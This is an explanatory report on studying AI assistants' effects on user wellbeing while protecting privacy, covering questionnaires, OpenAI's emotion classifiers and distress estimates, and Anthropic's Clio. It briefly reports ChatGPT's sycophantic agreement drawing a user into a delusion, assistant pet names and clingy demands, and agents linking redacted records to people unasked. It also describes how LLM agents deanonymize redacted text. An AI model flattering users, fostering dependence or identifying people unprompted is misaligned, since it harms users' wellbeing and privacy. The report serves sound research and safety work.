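# Privacy-preserving methods for learning how AI assistants affect their users' wellbeing

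## What developers want to know and why conversations are hard to study

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language. People use these programs to draft letters and fix code, and some use them to talk through a divorce or a bad night. The companies that run the assistants hold records of these conversations, which could help show whether an assistant harms its users but contain things that some users have told nobody else. Privacy-preserving methods are ways of learning about such harm while exposing as little as possible of what any one person wrote.

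Developers want to know about three outcomes. The first is distress, which ranges from low mood to thoughts of suicide. The second is dependence, meaning reliance on the assistant that is hard to give up or that crowds out other support. Researchers call this emotional dependence when people rely on the assistant for emotional support. The third is the decisions people make on the assistant's advice, such as leaving a partner or stopping a medicine.

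Openly emotional talk is a small part of what people do with general-purpose assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Practical guidance made up 28.8%, the largest share of any use. A developer looking for distress will therefore find it rarely, while advice that might lead to a bad decision could appear almost anywhere.

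### Signs, states and effects

A sign is something visible in a conversation, such as a user writing that she has nobody to talk to, or the assistant calling her "sweetie". A state is how the person is doing, such as being lonely or sleeping badly. An effect is a change in that state that the assistant caused.

What users write is an uncertain guide to how they feel. Someone who writes about having nobody to talk to may be a novelist drafting dialogue, and a very lonely person may ask only about spreadsheets. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for emotional signs in more than 3 million conversations. They present the results as "descriptive statistics" of how users talk, and expect the model to have misclassified some individual conversations.

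AI assistants can also affect users' wellbeing with hardly any sign of it in their conversations. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Yet loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Anyone reading their earlier chats for signs of loneliness would have found mostly requests for information and help with tasks.

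### One user over three months

Marta, an invented user, is a children's nurse in her thirties who moves to Inverness in March. That month she sends the assistant a few messages a week about recipes and shift rotas. In April she begins writing to it after late shifts and mentions that she has met nobody outside the ward. By May she is chatting with it for an hour every night. She writes that she has stopped phoning her sister and that the assistant is the only one who listens.

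Marta's use of the assistant and her signs of loneliness rise together, and the log fits several explanations. The most obvious is that the assistant made her lonelier. But she may have been lonely from the day she moved, turned to the assistant because of it, and taken a month to mention it. A run of night shifts may have both cut her off from friends and left her awake with her phone. The assistant may even have helped, and her May would have been worse without it. Or loneliness may have led her to the assistant, and the hours she then spent chatting replaced calls to her sister.

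Marta's log doesn't show how lonely she was in February or how lonely she would have been in May without the assistant. A questionnaire can measure the first if someone gives it to her in time. The second can't be observed, so researchers can only estimate it from comparable people who did not use the assistant, preferably people randomly assigned not to use it. A million logs like Marta's would not help, since they would all lack the same information.

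Studies of real users run into the same problem. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, weak connection predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Long studies also lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and only 439 of them answered again about a year later. The study corrected for this statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who left.

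### Four questionnaires

Researchers cannot determine a person's state from a conversation log, so they ask people to fill in questionnaires. Phang and colleagues narrowed emotional wellbeing to four measurable outcomes: loneliness, socialisation, emotional dependence and problematic use. The table gives the versions of the questionnaires used in a trial run jointly by OpenAI and MIT and reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

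| Outcome | Questionnaire | Items and answers | Example | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 (short UCLA Loneliness Scale) | 8 items, from 1 (never) to 4 (often) | "I lack companionship." | Lonelier |
| Socialisation | LSNS-6 (short Lubben Social Network Scale) | 6 items, from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people) | Number of friends one could call on for help | More contact and support |
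| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 (Affective Dependence Scale), "craving" items only | 5 of the 9 items, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot." | More dependent |
| Problematic use | PCUS (Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale) | 11 items, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot." | More compulsive or harmful use |

Fang and colleagues reverse-scored the positively worded items and then averaged all the items, so each score is on the same scale as the answers. Other studies add the items up. LSNS-6 totals range from 0 to 30, and *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* treats a total below 12, equivalent to an average below 2, as an indicator of social isolation.

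Loneliness and socialisation need separate measures because someone can have plenty of friends on the LSNS-6, a social network scale, and still score high on the ULS-8, a loneliness scale. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* defines loneliness as a perceived gap between the connection people want and the connection they have. Use and dependence also need separate measures. Among older adults in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) found less loneliness in those who used AI for company, but among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. This was a one-off survey, so it can't show whether AI use affected loneliness or loneliness affected AI use.

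The two questionnaires about dependence and problematic use are weaker measures. Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) designed the ADS-9 to measure dependence on another person, with one set of items on submission and another on craving. Fang and colleagues kept the craving items and replaced the other person with "the chatbot". The resulting items sometimes fit oddly. For example, one is about the emptiness a user feels when the chatbot "distances itself", which is hard to picture outside an outage or a change of model.

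The PCUS is newer, and studies have used different response scales for it. Its creators tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, according to the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026). The original answers run from 1 to 4, whereas the trial used 1 to 5, so raw scores are not comparable. The review gives a maximum total of 55, but eleven four-point items can total only 44. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, judged their five-point version valid. But when they tested whether all eleven items reflect one underlying trait, the fit was poor, with an error index of 0.178 where researchers usually want less than 0.08. The review lists at least six competing instruments.

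None of the four questionnaires covers acute distress or what people did with the assistant's advice. If Marta asks whether to resign and then logs off, neither her chat history nor her questionnaire scores will show what she decided.

### What makes conversations sensitive

Chat logs can contain a user's address, for example from a request for help with a tenancy letter. They can also contain details about people who never agreed to share them, such as a sister's marriage or a colleague's drinking. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reviews research on why people disclose so much to chatbots. The reasons include a sense of anonymity, replies that seem empathetic and do not judge, and the relief of unburdening oneself. These may well also attract people who are struggling, so the conversations that matter most for wellbeing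 are likely to be among the most private.

Software that looks for names and numbers catches only some of the sensitive information in conversations. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied real conversations with commercial GPT models and found identifying details in unexpected places, 48% of the time in translation and 16% of the time in code editing. Detecting those details still missed sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences and drug habits, which can come up without a name.

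Developers have other reasons not to simply read the logs. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), who introduced Anthropic's system for grouped summaries in *Clio*, write that repetitive and sometimes distressing material strains reviewers, and that no human team could read millions of messages a day. They add that competition discourages companies from publishing what they learn.

### Why removing names is not enough

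Suppose a developer deletes Marta's name, address and phone number from a conversation. The remaining text still describes a children's nurse in her thirties who moved to Inverness in March and has a sister she used to phone. Very few people fit this combination of details, even though many fit each one.

Statisticians have known for decades that people can be identified from tables of data that don't include their names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population, and describes how researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Free text used to be safer in practice because someone had to read it and look for matches by hand, but language models now do that work. In the paper's attack, a model condenses a person's writing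 into a profile. An agent then searches the web for people who fit the profile, checks the candidates against the details, and either names someone or abstains.

The researchers tested the agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News, after removing details that directly identified them. The agent correctly named 226 of them, and 90% of the names it proposed were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. But these users had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

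Anthropic's interviewing tool interviewed 125 scientists about their use of AI, and these interviews are a closer parallel to chat logs. Anthropic published the transcripts with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 that mentioned published work and traced six to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33 participants. Anthropic told Li that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, report that agents also traced redacted conversations between people and AI systems to specific individuals. In their controlled tests, agents sometimes linked records to people without being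 asked.

Scientists who describe their own papers are easy to identify, so these results do not show what share of ordinary users a stranger could find. Marta has no publications, but a colleague or former husband would already know far more about her than a search engine could find, and might need only one paragraph to recognize her. Heavier redaction would protect her better, but it would also remove the details about her move, shifts and sister that a researcher would need to understand her loneliness.

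### Kinds of harm, and from whom

Identity linkage, or re-identification, means connecting a record to a person, as when someone works out that a transcript is Marta's. Attribute disclosure means learning something about a person, which can happen without finding their record. If a report stated that every nurse from Marta's hospital in a dataset had discussed quitting, anyone who knew that Marta was a nurse there and was in the dataset would know that she had discussed it. Disclosure about a small group exposes its members together. Tamkin and colleagues count this as a breach of privacy even if no individual stands out, and give a village of 100 people and a business of 15 as examples.

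The privacy risk also depends on who sees the data. The developer's staff can access the raw conversations unless something prevents them. Readers of published results see only what the developer releases, but they can combine it with anything else they know. Third parties may obtain the raw data through a break-in, a court order or a mistake. Nezhad and colleagues recount that in 2023 a sharing feature caused private conversations with Google's Bard to appear in search results.

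A safeguard against one of these parties may not protect against another. Phang and colleagues had software label the conversations so that no person read them. This kept users' words from the researchers, but it would not have stopped a thief from taking the original chats. To follow users over time, they also tied the labels to internal account identifiers, and a label such as "potentially dependent" is sensitive information about a person. Blurring published figures protects people from readers but does not limit staff access.

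Some methods analyse conversations for signs of users' wellbeing, while others ask users to take part in research. Automated classifiers count these signs across millions of conversations and return only labels. Grouped summaries, such as Clio's, describe what many conversations have in common and can reveal subjects that nobody thought to count. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any published result, which makes it harder for readers to learn about individuals but also makes the results less accurate. Sealed computation runs the analysis in a part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read, which guards against staff and some intruders. Researchers can also ask people about their wellbeing directly in surveys and interviews, and compare their answers with chat histories they donate. Cohort studies follow the same people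 over months, and randomised trials give the most direct evidence of effects. All these studies require consent, and the people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

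## Counting signs of distress and dependence with automated classifiers

A classifier here is a language model that takes a conversation and a question about it and returns a label from a fixed set, such as yes or no. The developer then counts the labels. OpenAI's first large attempt used EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 such questions that Phang and colleagues wrote for their study of ChatGPT and then published.

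### How EmoClassifiersV1 labels a conversation

The classifiers check for affective cues, meaning features of a message that express or invite emotion. Five top-level classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-doubt and dependence on the assistant. Twenty sub-classifiers cover narrower cues. Twelve of these apply to the user's messages and check, for example, whether the user is seeking comfort, prefers the chatbot to people or fears becoming addicted. Six apply to the assistant's messages and check for cues such as pet names or clingy demands. The last two apply to a message and its reply together and check, for example, whether the user and the assistant have adopted a title like "girlfriend".

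Suppose the software receives one of Marta's late-night conversations from May. It first discards the conversation if it isn't in English. Then it runs the five top-level classifiers. Each sub-classifier has one or more "parents" among those five and runs only if at least one parent returns yes. Otherwise, the software records a no for that sub-classifier. A chat about soup would normally need only the five top-level classifiers, while a chat in which Marta says she has stopped phoning her sister would probably trigger several sub-classifiers too.

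This shortcut saves a lot of computing. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25. But it loses anything the parent classifiers miss. For example, if the assistant calls a cheerful user "sweetie" in the middle of a recipe and no parent classifier fires, the pet name won't be recorded.

Each prompt contains the question, some general rules and sometimes examples of what should and shouldn't count. The model can answer yes, no or unsure. It should ignore any story the user wants help writing, so it shouldn't count a novelist's lonely dialogue if the conversation makes clear that it is fiction. It should answer no when there is no emotional content, and may answer no when a message is too short to judge.

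In the standard version, each sub-classifier examines one message or exchange at a time, and a single positive result flags the whole conversation. For the study of real ChatGPT traffic, Phang and colleagues instead classified each whole conversation in one query. In both versions, a user's score on a classifier is the share of their conversations that it flags.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against "a small set of internal conversation examples" but published no error rates, so the accuracy of the labels is harder to judge. They also built a second version with 53 classifiers, some of which used several wordings of the same question to make the answers more reliable. They ran it only on conversations from the trial they conducted alongside this study.

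Because the prompts are public, people outside OpenAI can use them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, applied some of the published classifiers to the chats of Allan Brooks, a user whom ChatGPT had drawn into a delusion. Futurism reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed Brooks's uniqueness. The first figure came from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Neither figure has a baseline. ChatGPT may also have agreed with most users in ordinary chats, so researchers would need to run the same classifiers on those chats to learn how unusual Brooks's were.

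### The 2025 study of ChatGPT's voice users

Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use more than typing does. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had each been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day of the study. Once someone qualified as a power user, the researchers analysed all of that person's voice conversations from then on. The classifiers worked from text transcripts, so they could not detect a shaking voice or a long silence.

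Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and triggered some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. The researchers then looked more closely at the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Most of them almost never triggered most of the classifiers, but the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) concludes that an average across the platform can hide an effect on a group this small.

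The high end of this distribution is more trustworthy than the low end. A user whose rate is below 1% might have written nothing emotional, since a classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 200 would be enough to produce such a rate. Occasional errors can't explain a rate of 50%. The classifier would have to consistently misread one person's way of talking, which is possible but unlikely to account for everyone with rates that high.

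The researchers also followed the power users for up to three months. For each user and each classifier, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered it, and fitted a straight line through the daily shares:

share on day t = a + b × t

The slope b summarises the trend. If the share of someone's conversations that seek support rises steadily from 10% to 40% over 30 days, b is one percentage point a day. Phang and colleagues plotted slopes only for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the top half of the group. Most slopes were flat or slightly negative, but a few users showed a clear rise.

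The flat trends for most users are only weak reassurance, because each person's record starts once their use was already among the heaviest. If Marta had joined the group in May, her record would omit her quiet March, her April, and most of the rise. People selected at a peak also tend to return towards their usual level, which could explain some of the negative slopes. Phang and colleagues write that they lacked the information to tell whether ChatGPT or something else in users' lives caused the increases in cues.

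These counts can easily mislead about causes. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice chats three to ten times as often as typed ones. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in an accompanying trial, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more affective cues. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

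### Checking the labels against a survey

In November 2024 OpenAI showed both groups a pop-up survey of 11 questions and received 4,076 replies, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority in either group called it a friend. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode had launched on phones.

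The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people, who had answered the survey and held enough of their conversations in English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the top-level classifiers more often, as well as the sub-classifiers for affection and for seeking support. So the labels do reflect something that users recognise in themselves. But most of the survey questions were about people's attitude to ChatGPT, and the survey included none of the standard questionnaires on loneliness or dependence. The comparison therefore supports using the labels to measure how people relate to the assistant, but gives much weaker support for using them to measure wellbeing.

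To make this comparison, OpenAI had to match each person's labels to their survey answers. The classification software kept no text, but the labels and survey answers shared an internal identifier. Phang and colleagues write in their privacy appendix that they did not use the identifier to attach any other information, and that they analysed the random sample's survey answers only in aggregate.

The analysis was therefore automated, but it was not anonymous within the company. The promise not to attach other information governs staff behaviour, but the identifier would presumably have let someone break it. OpenAI could have replaced each identifier with a random code and destroyed the key once the study ended. This would not have changed the slopes or the survey comparison, and it would have made a leftover file of labels harder to trace to anyone.

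### OpenAI's estimates of severe distress

A classifier counts only the signs it was built to detect. The voice study looked for fairly ordinary emotional cues, and OpenAI was not yet searching systematically for serious crises. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

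In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of weekly rates of severe distress among ChatGPT users in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these rates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
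|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. The two suicide figures are also based on different definitions.

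OpenAI involved clinicians heavily in this work, but mostly to judge the model's replies rather than the classifiers' accuracy. Outside experts reviewed the definitions of each kind of distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists then rated more than 1,800 of the model's replies, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This agreement rate does not measure how often the software is right when it flags a user as suicidal, and OpenAI published no figure for that.

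The same announcement reports high scores for the model's replies in test conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, such as 91% compliance in conversations about suicide. These scores are also easy to mistake for the accuracy of the estimates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on its new tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI called the rates its best current estimates and warned that they might "change materially", but they seem to have remained the standard figures. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) still relied on the October 2025 estimate for suicide. OpenAI released figures on teenagers in October 2026, but the ones that reached the press were about time spent using ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported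 that average and added that less than 2% of teenagers chatted for over three hours straight.

### Why most flags for a rare sign can be wrong

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the sign whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the sign whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of people who actually have the sign.

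Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens a million users, and the true prevalence is 0.15%. The accuracy figures are invented, but they would be respectable for a classifier of this kind.

- 1,500 people have the sign. The classifier flags 1,350 of them and misses 150.
- 998,500 people do not have it. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 9,985 people.
- Of the 11,335 people flagged, only 1,350 have the sign, or 12%.

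The classifier wrongly flags only a small share of the people without the sign, but there are so many of them that its false flags outnumber its correct ones by seven to one. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to a medical test for a rare disease. The problem nearly disappears when the sign is common. If 10% of users had it, the same classifier would be correct for 91% of the people it flagged.

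A developer who knows the error rates can correct the total, even without knowing which flags are wrong. The observed rate of flags consists of the correct ones and the false ones:

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the observed rate is 1.1335%. The numerator is 0.011335 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.001335 and the denominator is 0.89, so the result is 0.15%, which matches the true rate.

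But the correction requires a very accurate estimate of the classifier's specificity. An error of a tenth of a percentage point can make a stable problem look like a crisis or hide most of it. Suppose the developer believes the specificity is 99% when it is really 98.9%. The classifier now produces about 1,000 more false flags, and the observed rate rises to 1.233%. The developer applies the formula with the wrong specificity and gets 0.26%, nearly double the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the developer gets 0.04%.

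Measuring specificity that precisely requires a large test set. To estimate a false-positive rate of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check around 38,000 cases without the sign. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on 500 such cases, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, four times the prevalence in the example. The cases should come from ordinary traffic, so validating a privacy-preserving count properly could require people to read tens of thousands of private conversations. Users who agree to share their chats could supply some of them, though they may not write like other users.

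If OpenAI's published 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, the classifier's specificity must be at least about 99.85%, because a lower specificity would by itself falsely flag more than 0.15% of users. This is much better than the invented classifier above, but it still leaves a wide range of possible true rates. With a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 90%, a raw rate of 0.15% would mean a true prevalence of only about 0.06%, and two in three flags would be wrong. With no false flags and a sensitivity of 50%, the true prevalence would be 0.3%. OpenAI may also have corrected the rate or checked flags a second time before publishing, but it does not describe doing so. The estimates are good evidence that very many people show these signs, but weak evidence for any exact number or for ranking one sign above another.

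Changes in the rate of flagged conversations are somewhat more reliable than the rate itself. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, the false flags largely cancel out when a developer subtracts one month's rate from the next. That requires the same classifier and a similar mix of users, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. To keep measurements comparable when the classifier changes, a developer could run the old and new versions side by side for a while, or run the new version on old conversations if it still has them.

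False flags matter even more when someone acts on a single flag. A count can still be useful despite false flags if the developer can estimate how many there are, but an alert to a parent concerns one particular child. Making alerts stricter reduces false alarms but misses more real crises. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts, and that no parental alerts arrived. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI disputed the test, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The dispute concerns the alert system, so it does not show how accurate OpenAI's population estimates are.

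### Long conversations, other languages and silence

Classifiers that examine one message at a time are also more likely to wrongly flag longer conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, a conversation with 10 messages has about a 10% chance of at least one false positive, and a conversation with 100 messages has a 63% chance. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they wrote exactly like everyone else.

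Phang and colleagues propose an adjustment. They choose a standard length of K messages and ask how likely it is that K messages drawn at random from the conversation would include at least one that fired. For a conversation of N messages, of which m fired, the score is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. One yes in a conversation of 100 messages, with K set to 10, then counts as 0.1 instead of 1. Conversations shorter than K keep their plain yes or no. When the researchers applied this to the trial's conversations, heavier users still showed more cues, but the gap narrowed.

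Judging a whole conversation in one query, as they did for real traffic, avoids this build-up of errors. Errors can build up again when a developer counts people by the week. If a single flagged message were enough to count someone, a classifier that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would flag about 1% of the people who sent 100 messages that week, several times the rates OpenAI published. OpenAI does not explain how it turns results for messages into counts of users, so it is unclear whether its figures have this problem.

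The voice study also covered only English conversations, and OpenAI excluded users who reported being under 18. People express loneliness differently in different languages, and a prompt that works on American English might miss an understated complaint in Japanese or mistake ordinary affection in Brazilian Portuguese for attachment. Even with translated prompts, someone would need to measure the error rates again in each language, which takes a lot of reading.

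Even a perfect classifier can't detect distress that users never mention. Marta wrote nothing about being lonely until April, so such a classifier would have found no loneliness in her March conversations, whatever she was feeling. The share of distress that users mention can also change. Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to talk about their feelings. Respondents said that being able to delete their disclosures would increase their willingness the most, while an extra login step would reduce it. The situations were imagined, and people may behave differently with a real chatbot. But if their answers are a fair guide, a developer that improved its delete button could count more distressed users simply because more of them felt safe enough to mention their distress.

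## How Clio turns conversations into grouped summaries

Clio is Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. It starts with questions that apply to almost any conversation, such as what the user wants. A language model answers them for each conversation in its own words. Clio then groups similar answers and shows analysts a title, a short description and a size for each group. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in 2026.

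### One conversation about a divorce

Suppose Marta's assistant is Claude. One night in May she writes that she and her husband, Pavel, separated in January and that he won't leave their flat in Leeds. She pastes in a letter from his solicitor, asks whether she can make Pavel sell, and wants help with a reply. Near the end she mentions that she has barely slept for weeks and has nobody to talk to.

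Clio works on a random sample, so it may never process Marta's conversation. Tamkin and colleagues describe two ways to draw the sample. Analysts can pick conversations at random, which gives each one the same chance of being selected, or they can pick Claude's replies at random and keep one per conversation, which favours long conversations like Marta's. They can also screen conversations first with a yes-or-no question and keep only those that pass.

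A model then reads the whole conversation and answers one or more facets, though a program can compute some of them, such as the number of messages, without a model. For other facets, the model acts as a classifier and gives a number or a label from a fixed list. Clio's grouped summaries come from the open-ended facets, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model is told to answer this one in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns, which is Clio's first privacy layer. Marta's conversation might become: "The user's overall request for the assistant is to explain how to divide a home after a separation and to draft a reply to a lawyer."

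The summary omits Pavel and Leeds. It also omits Marta's loneliness, because the question was about her request. An analyst interested in loneliness would need a different facet.

Next, a second model turns the answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that act as coordinates. Answers with similar meanings get similar coordinates, so Marta's is near one about splitting a pension and far from one about a soup recipe. The facet determines what counts as similar. If the facet had been the user's writing style, Marta's answer might be close to that of a programmer who pastes in long documents.

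Clio groups these points with a standard method called k-means. An analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. In doing so it reduces the total

Σ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²

where xᵢ is the position of conversation i and c(i) is the centre of its group. Every conversation has to join a group, including one halfway between two centres. Tamkin and colleagues write that kinds of conversation shade into one another, so some of the borders are arbitrary. They keep their values of k secret because these could reveal how much coordinated misuse would escape notice.

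Clio's second privacy layer sets a minimum group size by discarding clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. The account minimum is needed because one person could meet the conversation minimum alone, for example by returning to the same divorce 200 times. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that is too small.

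A model then describes each remaining cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest ones from outside, and writes a name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster. Marta's cluster might be named "Explain property division and draft letters during divorce". According to Tamkin and colleagues, the model is again instructed to omit private information, which is the third layer. The naming prompt in their appendix doesn't contain that instruction, though the instruction may be in a list of requirements that changes with each facet. Either way, the model receives only summaries, so it can repeat only the private details that the first layer missed.

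In the fourth layer, another model scores each name and description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that contain private information. The descriptions below are invented.

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person or a very small group | Marta asked how to make Pavel sell their flat. |
| 2 | A particular organisation or community | Staff at a named children's ward asked about divorce. |
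| 3 | A few thousand people | Users in Inverness asked about dividing a home. |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of other information | Nurses on night shifts asked about dividing a home. |
| 5 | Nobody | Users asked about dividing a home after a separation. |

Tamkin and colleagues treated scores of 3 and above as acceptable when they tested the system. The score measures how easily someone could identify a person or group, not how sensitive the subject is. One example in the auditor's instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and is scored 5. Clio can therefore report on very painful subjects if enough people raise them.

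A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It gathers clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40 and has a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then removes duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to one of those that remain, and renames each category to fit its contents. With L levels, the number of clusters shrinks at each step by the factor

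(n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, each level has a tenth as many clusters as the one below it, so the middle level has about 100. Marta's cluster might end up under family law, and family law under legal and financial guidance. Analysts can also break a cluster down by other facets, such as the language users wrote in.

These protections apply to research. Anthropic also uses a safety version of Clio to find people who break its rules. That version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the cluster audit, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts.

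### Finding what nobody thought to count

None of OpenAI's 25 affective classifiers covers divorce. If thousands of people began asking an assistant, in a businesslike tone, to write the message that ended their marriage, all 25 could return "no". Clio can group conversations by what the user requested, which would probably bring these together, and an analyst browsing the clusters could notice them.

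Tamkin and colleagues tested this advantage in detecting misuse. They took 500,000 conversations, had Claude rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and compared the average rating of each cluster with the share that Anthropic's existing safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures were broadly consistent, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged players' discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and job seekers' requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details.

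The ratings in this comparison came from another model, Claude, so a disagreement could be Claude's mistake as easily as the classifier's. Staff can still use disagreements to decide where to look. A wellbeing team could use the same method on a loneliness classifier and might find, for example, that it kept flagging people writing eulogies.

Some problems are visible only across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier checking them one at a time had nothing to flag. Clio grouped the conversations into one large cluster, and staff then investigated the accounts.

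Clio is much worse at finding rare events. If an assistant persuaded six people to stop taking a medicine, the research version would discard their conversations because the group was too small, or hide them in a larger cluster about prescriptions. So the lack of a cluster is poor evidence that a harm isn't happening.

### How well Clio performed in 2024

The published tests used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to read conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe clusters. For the main test, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial transcripts in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of transcripts, about illegal or unethical subjects, accuracy was 84%.

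Clio formed the small clusters by itself, but the researchers supplied the 20 correct topics into which it sorted them. When they had it create the broad categories as well, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered fixing technology. The test transcripts were also tidier than a conversation like Marta's, because each was written to fit a single topic.

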